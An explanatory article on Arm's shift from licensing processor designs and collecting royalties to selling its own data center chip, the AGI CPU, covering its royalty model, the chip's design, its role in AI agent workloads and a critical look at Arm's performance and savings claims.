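# Arm's move from licensing chip designs to selling its own chips: the AGI CPU

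## How Arm earned money before it sold chips

Arm Holdings plc is a British company based in Cambridge that designs processors, the parts of a chip that run software. For more than three decades after its founding in 1990, it left making and selling chips to other companies. These licensees pay Arm for the right to use its technology, then pay a royalty on each chip they ship. At an event in March 2026, chief executive Rene Haas said that more than 350 billion Arm-based chips had shipped to date (Haas 2026, *Arm Everywhere*).

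At the same event Arm announced its own chip, the AGI CPU, a data center processor that it sells as a finished product. Meta is the lead partner. Commercial deliveries had not begun by early December 2026, so Arm was still earning its money from licence fees and royalties, which together make up its intellectual property (IP) business.

### Processors, cores and instruction sets

A central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's general-purpose processor. It runs the operating system and applications and directs the computer's other parts. The parts of a CPU that carry out instructions are called cores. A phone chip has a handful, and a server chip can have more than a hundred.

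Every core responds to a fixed list of basic commands, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. This list is its instruction set, which engineers also call its architecture. Software tools translate programs into these commands. A program translated for one instruction set will not run as it stands on a processor built for another, so an instruction set's value depends heavily on how much software already exists for it. This has given Arm a near-monopoly in phones. Arm's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to US regulators, puts its share of the main processors in smartphones above 99%, because all the important mobile operating systems depend on Arm processors. In servers the established instruction set is x86, which Intel and AMD use. Anyone may use RISC-V, a newer, open instruction set, without paying to license it.

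AI models need enormous amounts of repetitive arithmetic. Data centers do most of it on accelerators, chips built for that purpose, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A group of accelerators still needs a CPU, called the head node, to feed and manage it. Nvidia's Hopper accelerators relied on a separate x86 processor for this job, while the next generation, Grace Blackwell, came with an Arm-based one, as Haas told analysts in Arm's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

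The largest buyers of such equipment are the hyperscalers, the few companies with the biggest data centers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They used to fill their servers with merchant chips, which are finished chips that a manufacturer sells to any buyer, such as Intel's server processors. Amazon's Arm-based Graviton processor is not a merchant chip, because Amazon develops it for its own data centers.

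### One chip from design to phone

Arm earned royalties in the usual way from the Dimensity 9400, a phone chip from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. It told investors that the chip was among those increasing its smartphone royalties.

Work on such a chip begins at Arm, where designing a new processor can take two to three years. During that time Arm pays its engineers but earns nothing from the design. The licensee then pays Arm a fee for the design files, tools and technical support. Its engineers combine Arm's cores with the other parts a phone chip needs, such as those for image processing and wireless connections, which Arm estimates takes another two to three years. The licensee then sends the complete layout to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. This step is called the tape-out.

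The foundry makes the chips and bills the licensee, which sells them to phone makers. The licensee owes Arm a royalty on each chip it ships, usually a percentage of the chip's average selling price and sometimes a fixed fee per unit. If a $1,000 phone contains a processor that cost the phone maker $100, a percentage royalty is based on the $100. The phone maker and the foundry owe Arm nothing for that chip.

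A hyperscaler that licenses Arm's designs itself avoids paying a chip company's margin, but Arm still collects its royalty. Amazon, for example, licenses designs from Arm, develops its Graviton chips, pays a foundry to make them and installs them in its own data centers.

Arm therefore spends money on a design years before the royalties arrive. Royalties can then last a long time, because many chips stay in production for a decade or more, as Haas (2026) told the shareholders of Arm's parent company in *Message from Arm CEO*. Arm also relies on its licensees to count the chips they ship. It books a royalty in the quarter in which the licensee ships the chip, using an estimate based on sales trends, forecasts and market research. It corrects the figure when the licensee reports, and sometimes again after an audit, as Arm (2026) explained in its May letter to shareholders.

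### A supplier to companies that compete with each other

Acorn Computers, Apple Computer and the chip maker VLSI Technology set up Arm as a joint venture in 1990. They wanted a processor that was fast, easy to program and used little power. Low power use mattered a great deal in one of the first products to use it, a battery-powered forerunner of the tablet. Mobile phones also needed low-power processors, and Arm's designs became popular in them in the mid-1990s. As the phone market grew, more chip companies entered it. They needed efficient processors, and many licensed Arm's.

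Licensees paid Arm an upfront fee for access to its designs and a negotiated royalty on their sales. In *Flexible Licensing, Boundless Innovation*, Will Abbey, writing as Arm's chief commercial officer, credits this model with making licensed cores the normal way for chip companies to speed up their work. Arm expects to license each design to several customers, so it can charge each of them only part of the development cost. A company that designed its own processor would bear the whole cost, and if it also chose its own instruction set, it would start with no software.

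Arm's licences were generally non-exclusive, and its licensees competed with one another. The customers listed in its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for fiscal 2026 include Qualcomm and MediaTek, which sell competing phone chips; Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out competing cloud services; and Intel and AMD. Arm had no chip of its own competing with its customers' products. If a phone maker replaced Qualcomm's chip with MediaTek's, Arm collected a royalty from MediaTek instead, though the amount could differ because royalty rates varied between contracts.

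Because a core and the chip around it take years to develop, Arm works closely with its customers' research departments and, by its own account, learns much about their future products. A chip company can share such plans more comfortably with a supplier that sells no chips. Since launching the AGI CPU, Arm has told shareholders that customers who perceive a conflict of interest may withhold sensitive plans.

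Licensees had defended this neutrality before. In 2020 Nvidia, itself a licensee, agreed to buy Arm. Qualcomm and others objected, and regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union raised concerns. The parties gave up the deal in February 2022.

### What a licensee buys

Arm's licences differ mainly in how much design work Arm has already done and when the licensee pays. The table gives the usual terms, but contracts vary, and large customers negotiate their own.

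| Licence | What the licensee gets | Payment apart from royalties | Royalty on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core licence (Arm's term is Technology License Agreement) | A core designed by Arm, to build into the licensee's own chip | Negotiated fee at the start | Yes, normally at a higher rate than under an architecture licence |
| Architecture licence | The right to design its own cores that run Arm's instruction set | Negotiated fee | Yes, normally at a lower rate |
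| Arm Total Access (subscription) | A wide range of current Arm designs, with tools, support and manufacturing rights | Annual fee that rises with use; no further licence fee at tape-out | Yes, with a discount for using more Arm products in one chip |
| Arm Flexible Access (subscription) | A range of established designs to experiment with | Annual fee from $0; any licence fee falls due at tape-out, only for designs in the final chip | Yes |
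| Compute subsystem (CSS) | A larger block of Arm designs, already assembled and tested | Negotiated fee | Yes, at about twice the rate for a current core |

A core licence and an architecture licence both lead to a chip that runs Arm software, but they differ in who designs the core. With a core licence, the licensee uses Arm's core with little or no change. SemiAnalysis' *Arm and a Leg*, written in about 2023, gave as examples MediaTek, which used Arm's cores unchanged, and Qualcomm, which customised them slightly. With an architecture licence, the licensee receives the rules of the instruction set and has to design the core itself, which takes a large and skilled team. According to SemiAnalysis, the core licence costs more and carries the higher royalty, all else being equal, because Arm has done more of the work. Arm counts a shift of customers towards architecture licences, which earn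 it less per chip, among its business risks.

Under the standard core licence, a customer had to pay before it could find out whether a core suited its chip, and whether or not the core ever reached production. Arm introduced its first subscription in July 2019 to solve this problem, according to AnandTech's *Arm Flexible Access*. At launch, the entry package cost $75,000 a year and the standard one $200,000, according to *Arm shakes up the IP game*. Arm has since cut the lowest annual fee to zero. The subscription suits small companies in particular. Raspberry Pi, which makes low-cost computers, used it to try out several of Arm's small cores for a microcontroller before choosing one. In its launch slides, Arm (2019) also promised subscribers a flat royalty rate, known in advance and fixed for the life of a given product configuration.

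Total Access followed in 2020 and serves larger customers. It comes in three packages, which Arm updates every quarter, and the price is negotiated. At the end of March 2026 Arm had 56 Total Access licences, up from 44 a year before, and 329 Flexible Access licences. More than half of its 30 largest customers were on Total Access. A subscriber can add an Arm graphics processor to a chip with Arm cores without paying a separate licence fee, and Abbey reports that subscribers end up using more of Arm's designs. This helps Arm later because the royalty on a chip typically rises with the number of Arm products in it, even after the discount.

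### How the royalty rate rose

For a long time the royalty was small. *ARM raises royalty rate with Cortex* (Clarke, 2010) reports that in late 2009 Tim Score, then Arm's finance chief, told analysts that Arm had typically charged 1% of the chip price and that the newer Cortex cores brought in slightly more. The next detailed figures came in July 2025, when Jason Child, the current finance chief, gave approximate rates for chips in premium phones.

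| Technology | Approximate royalty rate | Royalty on a chip priced at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores before Cortex | 1% | $1 |
| Early Cortex cores (2009) | 1.1–1.2% | $1.10–1.20 |
| Armv8 | 2.5–3% | $2.50–3 |
| Armv9 | 5% | $5 |
| First CSS designs | 10% | $10 |
| Newer CSS designs | Above 10% | More than $10 |

Armv8 and Armv9 are successive versions of the instruction set. Armv9 cores added capabilities, including instructions that speed up language models on the device, and Arm roughly doubled its royalty rate when it introduced them. The rate has also risen gradually with each later generation of Armv9 cores. Arm says it is sharing in the extra value it creates. At Arm's March 2026 event, an executive recalled customers saying that a better benchmark score would let them charge more for their chips, and that they would gladly pass some of the gain to Arm. This explanation is plausible,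 but it comes from Arm. Phone chip makers also have no other source for an instruction set that runs existing phone software, which must have helped Arm in the negotiations.

A new royalty rate takes years to fully affect Arm's revenue, because old chips keep selling on old terms. In the last breakdown Arm gave, for the first quarter of 2025, Armv9 brought in 31% of royalty revenue and Armv8 44%, according to *Arm 2026 Q1 Financials* (Smith and Cutress, 2025). The remaining 25% came from designs older than Armv8.

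The second doubling came from compute subsystems (CSS), which combine Arm's CPU cores with other Arm designs, such as the circuits that connect the cores. Arm tests that the whole block works before delivering it to the licensee. Arm introduced CSS for data center chips in 2023 and extended them to phones, PCs and cars. Xiaomi's XRING O1 and Samsung's Exynos 2500, both phone chips, were developed this way. Licensees pay about twice the Armv9 rate and save a good deal of engineering work. Haas told analysts in July 2025 that customers had asked for a better starting point because chips had become so complex and took so long to develop. By then Arm had sold 16 CSS licences to 10 companies, more than twice as many licences as a year earlier.

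The first three times a customer's original CSS came up for replacement, the customer chose a newer CSS at a rate above 10%. This is the best evidence that customers thought the higher rate worth paying. Child admitted that Arm had expected 10% to be close to the ceiling. Three deals are a small sample, though, and none shows how a customer would respond to a rate of 15 or 20%.

CSS also moved Arm most of the way towards a finished chip, and Arm was already describing the remaining steps to investors in 2025. Arm can deliver a CSS as code that describes the logic, which the licensee's engineers turn into a physical layout, or it can deliver the layout itself in the file format that foundries use. The next step is a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that a manufacturer combines with others in a single package, and the last is the complete chip. With a CSS in layout form, the licensee still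 adds its own circuits, pays the foundry, tests the chips and bears the loss if they do not sell. A company that sells the finished chip takes on all of that but receives the full price instead of a tenth of it.

### The business when Arm launched the chip

Arm's fiscal year 2026 ended on 31 March 2026, a week after the launch. Revenue was $4,920 million, 23% more than the year before. Royalties made up $2,613 million (53%) of this, and licences and other revenue made up the other $2,307 million (47%).

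Licence revenue can include money that stands in for royalties. Some customers commit to a minimum royalty in advance or pay a lump sum to lower their future rate, and Arm treats such payments as part of the fixed price of the contract. "Other" includes design services. Child acknowledged at the launch that part of the recent growth in this line came from a larger licensing and design agreement with SoftBank, the Japanese group that owns most of Arm. Arm's designs are in billions of devices, but its five largest customers supplied about 57% of revenue. They include SoftBank and Arm China, a separate company that distributes Arm's licences in China.

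Phones remained the largest single source of royalties, with their main processors accounting for about 46% of royalty revenue in fiscal 2025. Data center royalties were growing faster and more than doubled between the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and the last quarter of fiscal 2026. Arm estimates that its technology now accounts for about half of the CPU computing capacity at the top hyperscalers, up from about 18% around mid-2024.

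Arm's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods and services sold, was 97.5% for the year, or 98.2% on its adjusted measure. Its total cost of sales was $121 million. The margin is so high because Arm licenses designs, and licensees pay foundries to make the chips. Arm's costs therefore barely rise when licensees ship more chips, and supplying an existing core to another customer costs little beyond support.

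Arm's main expense is its engineers, and most of their pay is counted as research and development, which came to $2,776 million, or 56% of revenue. After that and other overheads, Arm had an operating profit of $900 million, a margin of 18.3%. Its adjusted operating margin was 43.0%, mainly because it excludes staff pay in shares. Some of the research spending was already going into chips. Smith and Cutress noted in July 2025 that part of Arm's hiring was to prepare for selling chiplets and complete processors. The fiscal 2026 results therefore include some of the new business's costs but none of its sales.

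The IP business has kept growing since the launch, though unevenly. In the quarter to June 2026, Arm (2026) reported revenue of $1.29 billion, up 22%, with licences and royalties rising at nearly the same pace. In the following quarter revenue rose 27% to $1.44 billion, but AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings* shows that most of the growth came from licences, which grew 50% while royalties grew only 8%.

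## What the AGI CPU is and what it does in a data center

The AGI CPU is a general-purpose server processor. Arm built it from CSS V3, a compute subsystem that it also licenses, so licensees already had access to much of the chip's design. The AGI CPU has up to 136 cores. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 has 132 cores of the same type, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm AGI CPU Launched Establishing Arm as a Silicon Provider*.

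The AGI CPU runs the same operating systems, databases and web servers as other Arm server processors and leaves most of the arithmetic of AI models to accelerators. AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, but the chip is not an AI of that kind. When a reporter asked Haas in the press session after the launch whether AGI was more than a name, he answered that CPUs would be everywhere and would all have some AI component, and that the name seemed to fit (transcript in Arm, 2026).

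### The parts of the chip

Arm sells the AGI CPU with 136, 128 or 64 cores. All three versions use the Neoverse V3, a fast core that Arm designed for servers. Each core has 2 MB of private cache, a small, fast memory for the data it is working on. Each core also has two vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. These units can handle the short number formats common in AI models, so the chip can do some of the models' arithmetic itself.

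The cores share a further 128 MB of cache, according to Arm's product page. Notebookcheck's *Arm unveils 136-core server CPU aimed at Xeon and Epyc* gives 272 MB, which is probably the total of the private caches (136 × 2 MB). The 3.7 GHz top speed Arm advertised at launch applies only to the 64-core version. The two larger versions reach 3.5 GHz, or 3.2 GHz when all their cores are busy.

The cores sit on two identical chiplets. TSMC makes them on N3P, a version of its 3-nanometre process, and each contains more than 50 billion transistors. Chip-making machines cannot print a piece much larger than 800 square millimetres, so designers often split a big processor in two. Each chiplet has 70 cores, and Arm switches off four of the 140 in its largest version so that it can still sell chips with a few faulty cores.

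Each chiplet also has its own memory controllers and outside connections, so a core can fetch data from the memory attached to its own chiplet without crossing to the other one. Arm says such a fetch takes less than 100 nanoseconds. Data that does have to cross uses a link that carries about 1 TB per second in each direction, more than the memory can supply, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm’s AGI Data Center CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip designers' conference in August.

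Twelve channels connect the processor to its memory. Each moves 8 bytes up to 8,800 million times a second, so together they carry about 845 GB per second. That is 6.2 GB per second for each of the 136 cores, which Arm rounds to 6. Reaching this speed requires the fastest memory modules and only one module per channel. Using two per channel adds capacity but lowers the rate to 6,400 million transfers a second and each core's share to 4.5 GB per second. Arm's reference server, a model design for server makers to copy, uses slightly slower modules that give each core 5.6 GB per second.

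The chip has 96 lanes of PCIe 6, a recent generation of the standard connection for accelerators, network cards and storage drives. It also supports CXL 3.0, which uses PCIe lanes to add memory beyond the chip's twelve memory channels or to let several servers share a pool of memory. This helps when memory is scarce, but lanes used for memory are not available for accelerators. Separate connections called CHI links are meant for future chiplets and accelerators that need to work more closely with the CPU.

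Arm rates the chip's thermal design power at 300 watts, which is roughly how much heat a server's cooling must remove during sustained work. The chip can exceed this figure. Arm's specifications list 300 watts as a preset within an adjustable range, and Agrawal writes in *Introducing the Arm AGI CPU 1OU Dual Node Reference Server* that the cooling in Arm's server can handle a 350-watt chip.

### Which parts of an agent's work run on the CPU

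An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next and then does it with other software. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug. The work might go as follows:

| Step | Runs on |
|---|---|
| Receive the request, check the user's permissions and collect the relevant files | CPU |
| Put the request in a queue and send it to a free accelerator | CPU |
| Run the model, which responds with an instruction to test the program | Accelerator |
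| Open a sandbox (an isolated environment where code can do no damage), compile the program and run the tests | CPU |
| Add the test results to the agent's record of the task and send it back to the model | CPU |
| Run the model again, which proposes a correction | Accelerator |
| Apply the correction and repeat the tests, returning to the model if they fail | CPU |
| Save the files and report to the user | CPU |

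A chatbot that answers from memory needs only the first three steps and the last. An agent may repeat the loop in the middle dozens of times, and each time the CPU has to compile, search, or query a database before the model can continue. Haas told investors that accelerators generate tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and CPUs distribute them.

The CPU steps can be spread across different machines. Arm's head of cloud AI, Mohamed Awad, described three places for the chip. It can be the head node for a group of accelerators in the same server. It can fill a separate rack next to the accelerators, where it runs the agents' tools and selects which model to call. Or it can run the services that manage the data center itself, such as networking, which agents also use more heavily than people do.

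If there are too few CPUs, requests pile up and expensive accelerators sit idle. Arm's *CEO Keynote* illustrates this with a drawing of 28 queued requests and two idle GPUs, but these figures are not measurements. Arm estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center uses about 30 million CPU cores today and will need 120 million once agents are common. The market researcher TrendForce predicts that servers will go from one CPU for every eight accelerators to one for every two, or even one for one, according to *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手* (彦秋, 2026).

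How much CPU an agent needs depends on its job. Compiling and testing software can occupy a core for a long time, so the speed of each core matters most. Ravi Malhotra, a director in Arm's cloud AI business, suggests running only one or two coding agents per core. A personal assistant mostly does short tasks, such as opening a web page. Malhotra explained to 陶 (2026), in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*, that one core can serve more of these agents, and that the total number of operations matters more than the speed of each operation.

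### Why each core runs one thread

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a core runs. Many x86 server processors let each core run two threads at once, a technique called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). While one thread waits for data from memory, the other can use the core's circuits, so the core usually gets more done in total. But the two threads share the core's cache and its portion of the memory bandwidth, and each tends to run more slowly than it would alone.

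The AGI CPU runs one thread per core, without simultaneous multithreading (SMT). Awad argues that SMT suits software that needs little memory bandwidth, whereas agent work needs about 4 to 6 GB per second for each thread. The design fits that estimate, since each core gets at most 6.2 GB per second and two threads would get only 3.1 each. In an AI data center, a slow thread also wastes accelerator time if an accelerator has to wait for it. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) adds a security reason, which is that SMT gives attackers one more way in.

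Leaving out SMT is a sensible choice for coding agents, but less clearly so for large numbers of short tasks, where total output matters more. It also sets Arm apart less than the company suggested at the launch. Owners of x86 servers can switch SMT off, and Intel's Sierra Forest and Clearwater Forest processors do not have it. When a journalist raised the Intel chips, Awad replied that they had too little memory bandwidth and slower cores.

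### How many chips fit in a rack

Data center operators plan by the rack, a cabinet with a fixed supply of power and cooling. Arm's reference server puts two AGI CPUs in a flat case, or blade, one rack unit high. Thirty blades hold 60 chips with 136 cores each, or 8,160 cores in total. At 1,100 watts per blade, they draw 33 kW, which fits a standard 36 kW air-cooled rack.

Supermicro, a server maker, has designed a denser, liquid-cooled rack. It holds 42 cases of eight chips each, for a total of 336 chips and 45,696 cores. The rack can supply 200 kW, and Awad said that it used only about 100 kW. This looks too low, because the processors alone would draw 100.8 kW at 300 watts each, before any memory, storage or networking. If each chip and the parts around it needed 550 watts, as in the air-cooled blade, the rack would draw about 185 kW. Liquid cooling saves some fan power, but hardly 85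 kW.

### The claim of twice the performance per rack

At the launch, Arm (2026) estimated that a rack of AGI CPUs delivered more than twice the performance of an x86 rack. Its slides compare two 36 kW racks, one with 8,160 Arm cores and the other with 17 x86 servers and 4,352 cores. Most of the claimed advantage comes from fitting 1.9 times as many cores into the same 36 kW. Each Arm core needs to do only about 7% more work than an x86 core to double the rack's total.

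The number of x86 servers therefore matters a lot, and Arm's assumption seems to favor Arm. Dividing 36 kW among 17 servers gives each about 2,100 watts. Two 500-watt processors use 1,000 watts of that, leaving 1,100 for everything else, compared with only 500 in Arm's own two-processor blade. Hotter processors need stronger fans, which may explain some of the difference, but the slides don't include a breakdown.

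Arm showed a chart comparing the work done by each core but didn't name the software it had used. The Next Platform read the chart as showing a lead of about 1.3 times per thread. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Awad says only that the comparison was an internal estimate using "industry-standard workloads".

In October 2026, Arm published a comparison of the AGI CPU with AMD's EPYC 9755 on seven workloads, using a method for testing CPUs on agent work that it had developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reported that the Arm chip was 20% faster on average, and that Arm calculated a rack of them would do nearly twice as much work. None of the three partners is neutral, since Meta and OpenAI are customers for the chip and Fujitsu is developing its own Arm-based server processor.

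The average hides large differences. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026) gives four of the results for single chips:

| Workload | What it involves | AGI CPU compared with EPYC 9755 |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Sorting text into categories | 97% faster |
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs in real software | 13% faster |
| Milvus | Searching a database by similarity of meaning | 5% slower |
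| MySQL | Reading and writing an ordinary database | 12% slower |

Much of the 20% lead comes from one result, fastText. Without it, the lead falls to about 7% if the 20% is a simple average of the seven results, or about 10% if Arm used a geometric mean, which is common for benchmarks. The AGI CPU would still be slightly ahead while using 200 watts less, which is a good result for a first product. But a company that mainly runs databases would have little reason to expect a 20% lead.

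Arm extended the single-chip comparison to the rack by again counting servers. A 24 kW supply runs 21 to 23 Arm servers but only 13 AMD servers at 1,700 watts each, so the Arm rack has 1.6 to 1.8 times as many. Combined with the 20% lead per chip, this puts the Arm rack ahead by a factor of roughly two. The AMD server in this comparison draws 400 watts less than the launch slides implied. At 1,700 watts each, the 36 kW supply from the launch could run 21 x86 servers if the rack had room for them, and Arm would have 1.5 times as many cores instead of 1.9.

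Arm commissioned no independent measurement that would settle this. The analyst firm Signal65 endorsed the October results but tested no hardware itself, according to HardverFokusz.hu. In the spring, XPU.pub's *Arm Chips Are Back, and This Time They Mean Business* pointed out that Arm had neither published standard benchmarks nor lent out systems for testing. There is also no agreed test for agent work. AMD, Intel and Arm each choose their own workloads and ways of combining the results, and Malhotra describes Arm's method as a starting point, not an industry standard. In late October, the technology site Tom's Hardware made its own first attempt at a test, described in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026). As of early December 2026, the public evidence for the chip's speed still came from Arm.

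### The claim of $10 billion saved per gigawatt

Arm also says that its chip can save up to $10 billion in capital spending for each gigawatt of data center capacity. When an investor asked for the calculation, Haas gave an outline "without giving you the entire formula". He said that a gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, that the number of CPU cores in it grows from 30 million to 120 million, and that Arm's chips use about half as much power as x86 chips. He first put the resulting savings at roughly $20 billion, then corrected the figure to $10 billion.

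The step from a saving in power to a saving in capital is missing, but one possible explanation fits the published numbers well. At 300 watts for 136 cores, 120 million Arm cores would use 265 megawatts. At 500 watts for 128 cores, the same number of x86 cores would use 469 megawatts. The difference is 204 megawatts, about a fifth of the data center's power, and a fifth of $50 billion is $10 billion. Arm has not confirmed that it calculated the figure this way.

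If it did, the $10 billion is the value of the capacity that the more efficient chips free up. An operator could build a smaller data center for the same work and keep some of the money. More likely, it would use the power for additional accelerators, spending as much as before but getting more computing, which is a benefit but not what most people would call a saving. The calculation also values each freed megawatt at the average cost of the whole data center, including the accelerators, which do not become cheaper when the CPUs use less power, and it leaves out the price of the CPUs.

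The result depends heavily on the forecast of 120 million cores. With today's 30 million, the same method gives a saving of only $2.6 billion. It would also be hard to power 120 million cores within a gigawatt. Including memory, fans and the other parts of Arm's reference server, they would draw about 485 megawatts even with Arm's chips, leaving barely half of the supply for accelerators and cooling. Arm's point that power will limit the number of CPUs is fair, but at these numbers it also applies to Arm's own chip.

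### How the chip compares with its rivals

On paper, the AGI CPU's clearest advantage over fast x86 processors is that it uses less power per core. The table's Intel figures come from The Next Platform, and its AMD figures come from XPU.pub.

| Processor | Cores | Clock speed under normal load | Rated power | Power per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 3.2 GHz | 300 W | 2.2 W |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 128 | 2.7 GHz | 500 W | 3.9 W |
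| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 2.0 GHz | 500 W | 3.9 W |
| Intel Xeon 6 (Sierra Forest) | 144 | 2.2 GHz | 330 W | 2.3 W |

Clock speeds are of little use for comparing different designs, because one core may do more in each cycle than another. XPU.pub notes that the previous generations of Neoverse and AMD cores were about equal on average but differed a good deal from program to program, much as the October results do. AMD's chip can also raise its clock to 4.1 GHz for short periods. Sierra Forest nearly matches Arm on power per core, but it uses Intel's smaller, slower type of core.

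Intel's newer Clearwater Forest may be a harder test for Arm's chip because it has 288 cores per processor, more than twice as many. A commenter in HeyMeco's forum thread *ARM AGI CPU* called the claim of double performance false for this reason, arguing that Intel's new cores are about as fast as the Neoverse V3 and use about as much power. This is one engineer's opinion, not a test result, but Arm's published rack comparisons use a 128-core AMD chip, so they don't address the objection.

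Nvidia's Vera is also an Arm-based processor. Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth as 1.2 TB per second, about 40% more than the AGI CPU's. Vera also has a fast direct link to Nvidia's GPUs, while the AGI CPU reaches them through PCIe. Awad told reporters that PCIe 6 was the fastest standard option when Arm began the design, and that Arm was considering Nvidia's link, NVLink, for later versions. Vera therefore looks like the stronger head node for Nvidia's accelerators, but the AGI CPU works with any accelerator that plugs into PCIe. Neither the direct link nor the accelerator matters much in a rack that only runs agents' tools.

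Comparing the AGI CPU with Amazon's Graviton5 is less useful to most buyers, because Amazon offers Graviton5 only through its own cloud. The two chips are closely related, and the forum commenter expects them to perform similarly. Awad says that software tuned for Graviton, or for Google's and Microsoft's Arm-based chips, runs well on the AGI CPU without further work. Arm is unlikely to publish a direct comparison. The Next Platform observes that Arm can hardly advertise its chip as better than those of the customers who pay it royalties, so its presentations compare the AGI CPU with x86 chips.

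AMD planned to ship its next generation of x86 chips, called Venice, during 2026. ServeTheHome expected new server platforms from AMD and Intel to have 16 memory channels, a third more than the AGI CPU, and to support faster memory modules. Arm's published figures compare the AGI CPU with the previous generation of x86 chips, but companies that receive it will be weighing it against these newer ones.

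## Why Arm decided to sell chips

Arm argued that by selling chips it could earn far more from data centers than it would from licences and royalties. It did not need its own chip to keep growing. When it launched the AGI CPU, its data center royalties had more than doubled in a year, and it expected revenue from its IP business alone to double to about $10 billion by FY2031.

### The limit on royalties

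Child put figures on this limit at the launch. Data centers were spending about $24 billion a year on CPUs, so if every one contained a compute subsystem and earned Arm a 10% royalty, Arm would receive $2.4 billion. A company that sells complete chips can compete for the whole $24 billion. Child expected this market to exceed $100 billion by FY2031, and told investors that Arm's opportunity would therefore grow from $2.4 billion to more than $100 billion.

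That comparison combines two changes. Counting the full price of each chip instead of a tenth of it multiplies the figure by ten, and market growth multiplies it by about four. Market growth would also raise royalties. On a $100 billion market, a 10% royalty could bring in up to $10 billion without Arm selling any chips. Arm also has to pay to make the chips it sells, so in Child's example a finished chip earns five times as much gross profit as a CSS royalty, not ten times.

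Royalties have a limit, though, and Arm was getting closer to it. Arm expects Arm-based servers to pass 60% of the total at the top hyperscalers by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026). Going from 60% to 100% would raise Arm's royalties from these companies by only two-thirds if nothing else changed. After that, those royalties could grow only if the companies bought more chips or more expensive ones, or if Arm raised its rates.

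Raising royalty rates takes time. Child said existing contracts already set the rates for 85% of the data center royalties Arm expects over the next five years. He gave this as a reason to trust the forecast, but it also means Arm cannot charge much more for most of those chips before FY2031.

Arm had been trying to raise its rates since at least 2019. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tech supplier Arm plans to hike prices* (2025) describes evidence from a December 2024 trial between Arm and Qualcomm, including a plan called Picasso to add about $1 billion to Arm's yearly smartphone revenue over roughly ten years, partly through higher royalties on Armv9 designs. In August 2019, Arm executives discussed raising rates by 300%. A customer that has since moved from an Armv8 core at 2.5% to a compute subsystem at 10% has had an increase of that size.

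Apple and Qualcomm could avoid much of the increase because both can design their own cores under an architecture licence. Haas wrote in an online chat that Arm had "rough legacy agreements" with the two companies, on the day Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up that designed such cores. This history supports Child's argument better than the $2.4 billion figure does, because it shows that Arm had spent years trying to earn more from each chip and that some of its largest customers were best able to refuse to pay more.

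### Buyers who do not design chips

A licence is useful only to a company that designs chips. Child said that in data centers this limited Arm's customers to hyperscalers that wanted to build their own chips. Arm could also sell finished chips to smaller cloud companies, telecoms operators and other large businesses. Awad added that well over 10,000 companies already ran software on Arm processors in the cloud and wanted to use the same software on their own premises. They cannot buy Amazon's Graviton or Microsoft's Cobalt chips to do so.

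Child's description leaves out the chip companies that license from Arm and can sell a processor to anyone. Ampere was already selling Arm-based server processors this way. Nvidia now offers its Vera processor separately from its accelerators, and Qualcomm has announced a data center processor called the Dragonfly C1000, as Haas noted in Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

Harlan Sur, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, raised this objection on the day of the launch. He listed seven companies working on Arm-based processors, three of which would sell them to others, and asked where Arm's own chip fitted in. Haas answered that power-efficient computing was in such demand that Arm could take buyers from x86. He had already told another analyst that Nvidia, which had hardly thought of CPUs as a business six months earlier, expected billions of dollars from Vera. Awad argued that companies usually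 design a chip for a particular system or accelerator, which left buyers who wanted a general-purpose Arm processor with too little choice.

Awad's answer fits the years when Arm was developing the chip better than late 2026. During those years, Ampere was one of the few companies selling such processors. Buyers now have more choices, and Arm would earn a royalty if they chose Nvidia's or Qualcomm's processors.

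Arm is also pursuing fewer new buyers than Child's list suggests. Awad said Arm would concentrate on the largest users of computing power, because every customer needs technical support. Haas acknowledged that Arm does not serve large parts of the business market because they use older software, and a finished Arm chip does not solve that problem. The customers Arm named at the launch included Meta, OpenAI, the software company SAP and the network company Cloudflare, all large companies with many engineers.

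Another analyst, Charles Shi of Needham, pointed out that the industry had been moving the other way, from buying finished chips to designing its own. A hyperscaler that buys from Arm today might switch to its own designs later. Haas doubted that hyperscalers could design every chip for every purpose, and said that some companies with very capable design teams still bought finished Arm-based chips from other companies. That is reasonable, but it also means that Arm's licensees can supply a buyer who does not want to design a chip. Arm's argument is strongest for a buyer like Meta, which was very large, had no CPU of its own and could not find a suitable one for sale.

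### AI agents and the size of the CPU market

Arm expects the CPU market to grow about fourfold in five years, or about 33% a year. It also forecasts a roughly fourfold rise in the CPU cores that AI agents will require per gigawatt, but the two forecasts measure different things. The market includes ordinary servers unrelated to agents, and its value depends on how many data centers companies build and on prices, which Child expects to rise as chips gain more cores.

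Haas recalled in July 2026 that Arm's $100 billion estimate had caused some surprise, because most people had been talking of $50 billion to $60 billion before the launch. That month AMD told analysts it expected $220 billion by the end of the decade. Child cited the same number as the latest estimate, but Arm left its own sales forecast unchanged.

AMD and Arm both have an incentive to estimate high, since both want investors to value them as suppliers to this market. Even the market's present size is uncertain. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called it a $50 billion market, about twice Arm's figure for 2026, when he asked why Arm could not secure more supply for the coming year. The estimates may also define the market differently.

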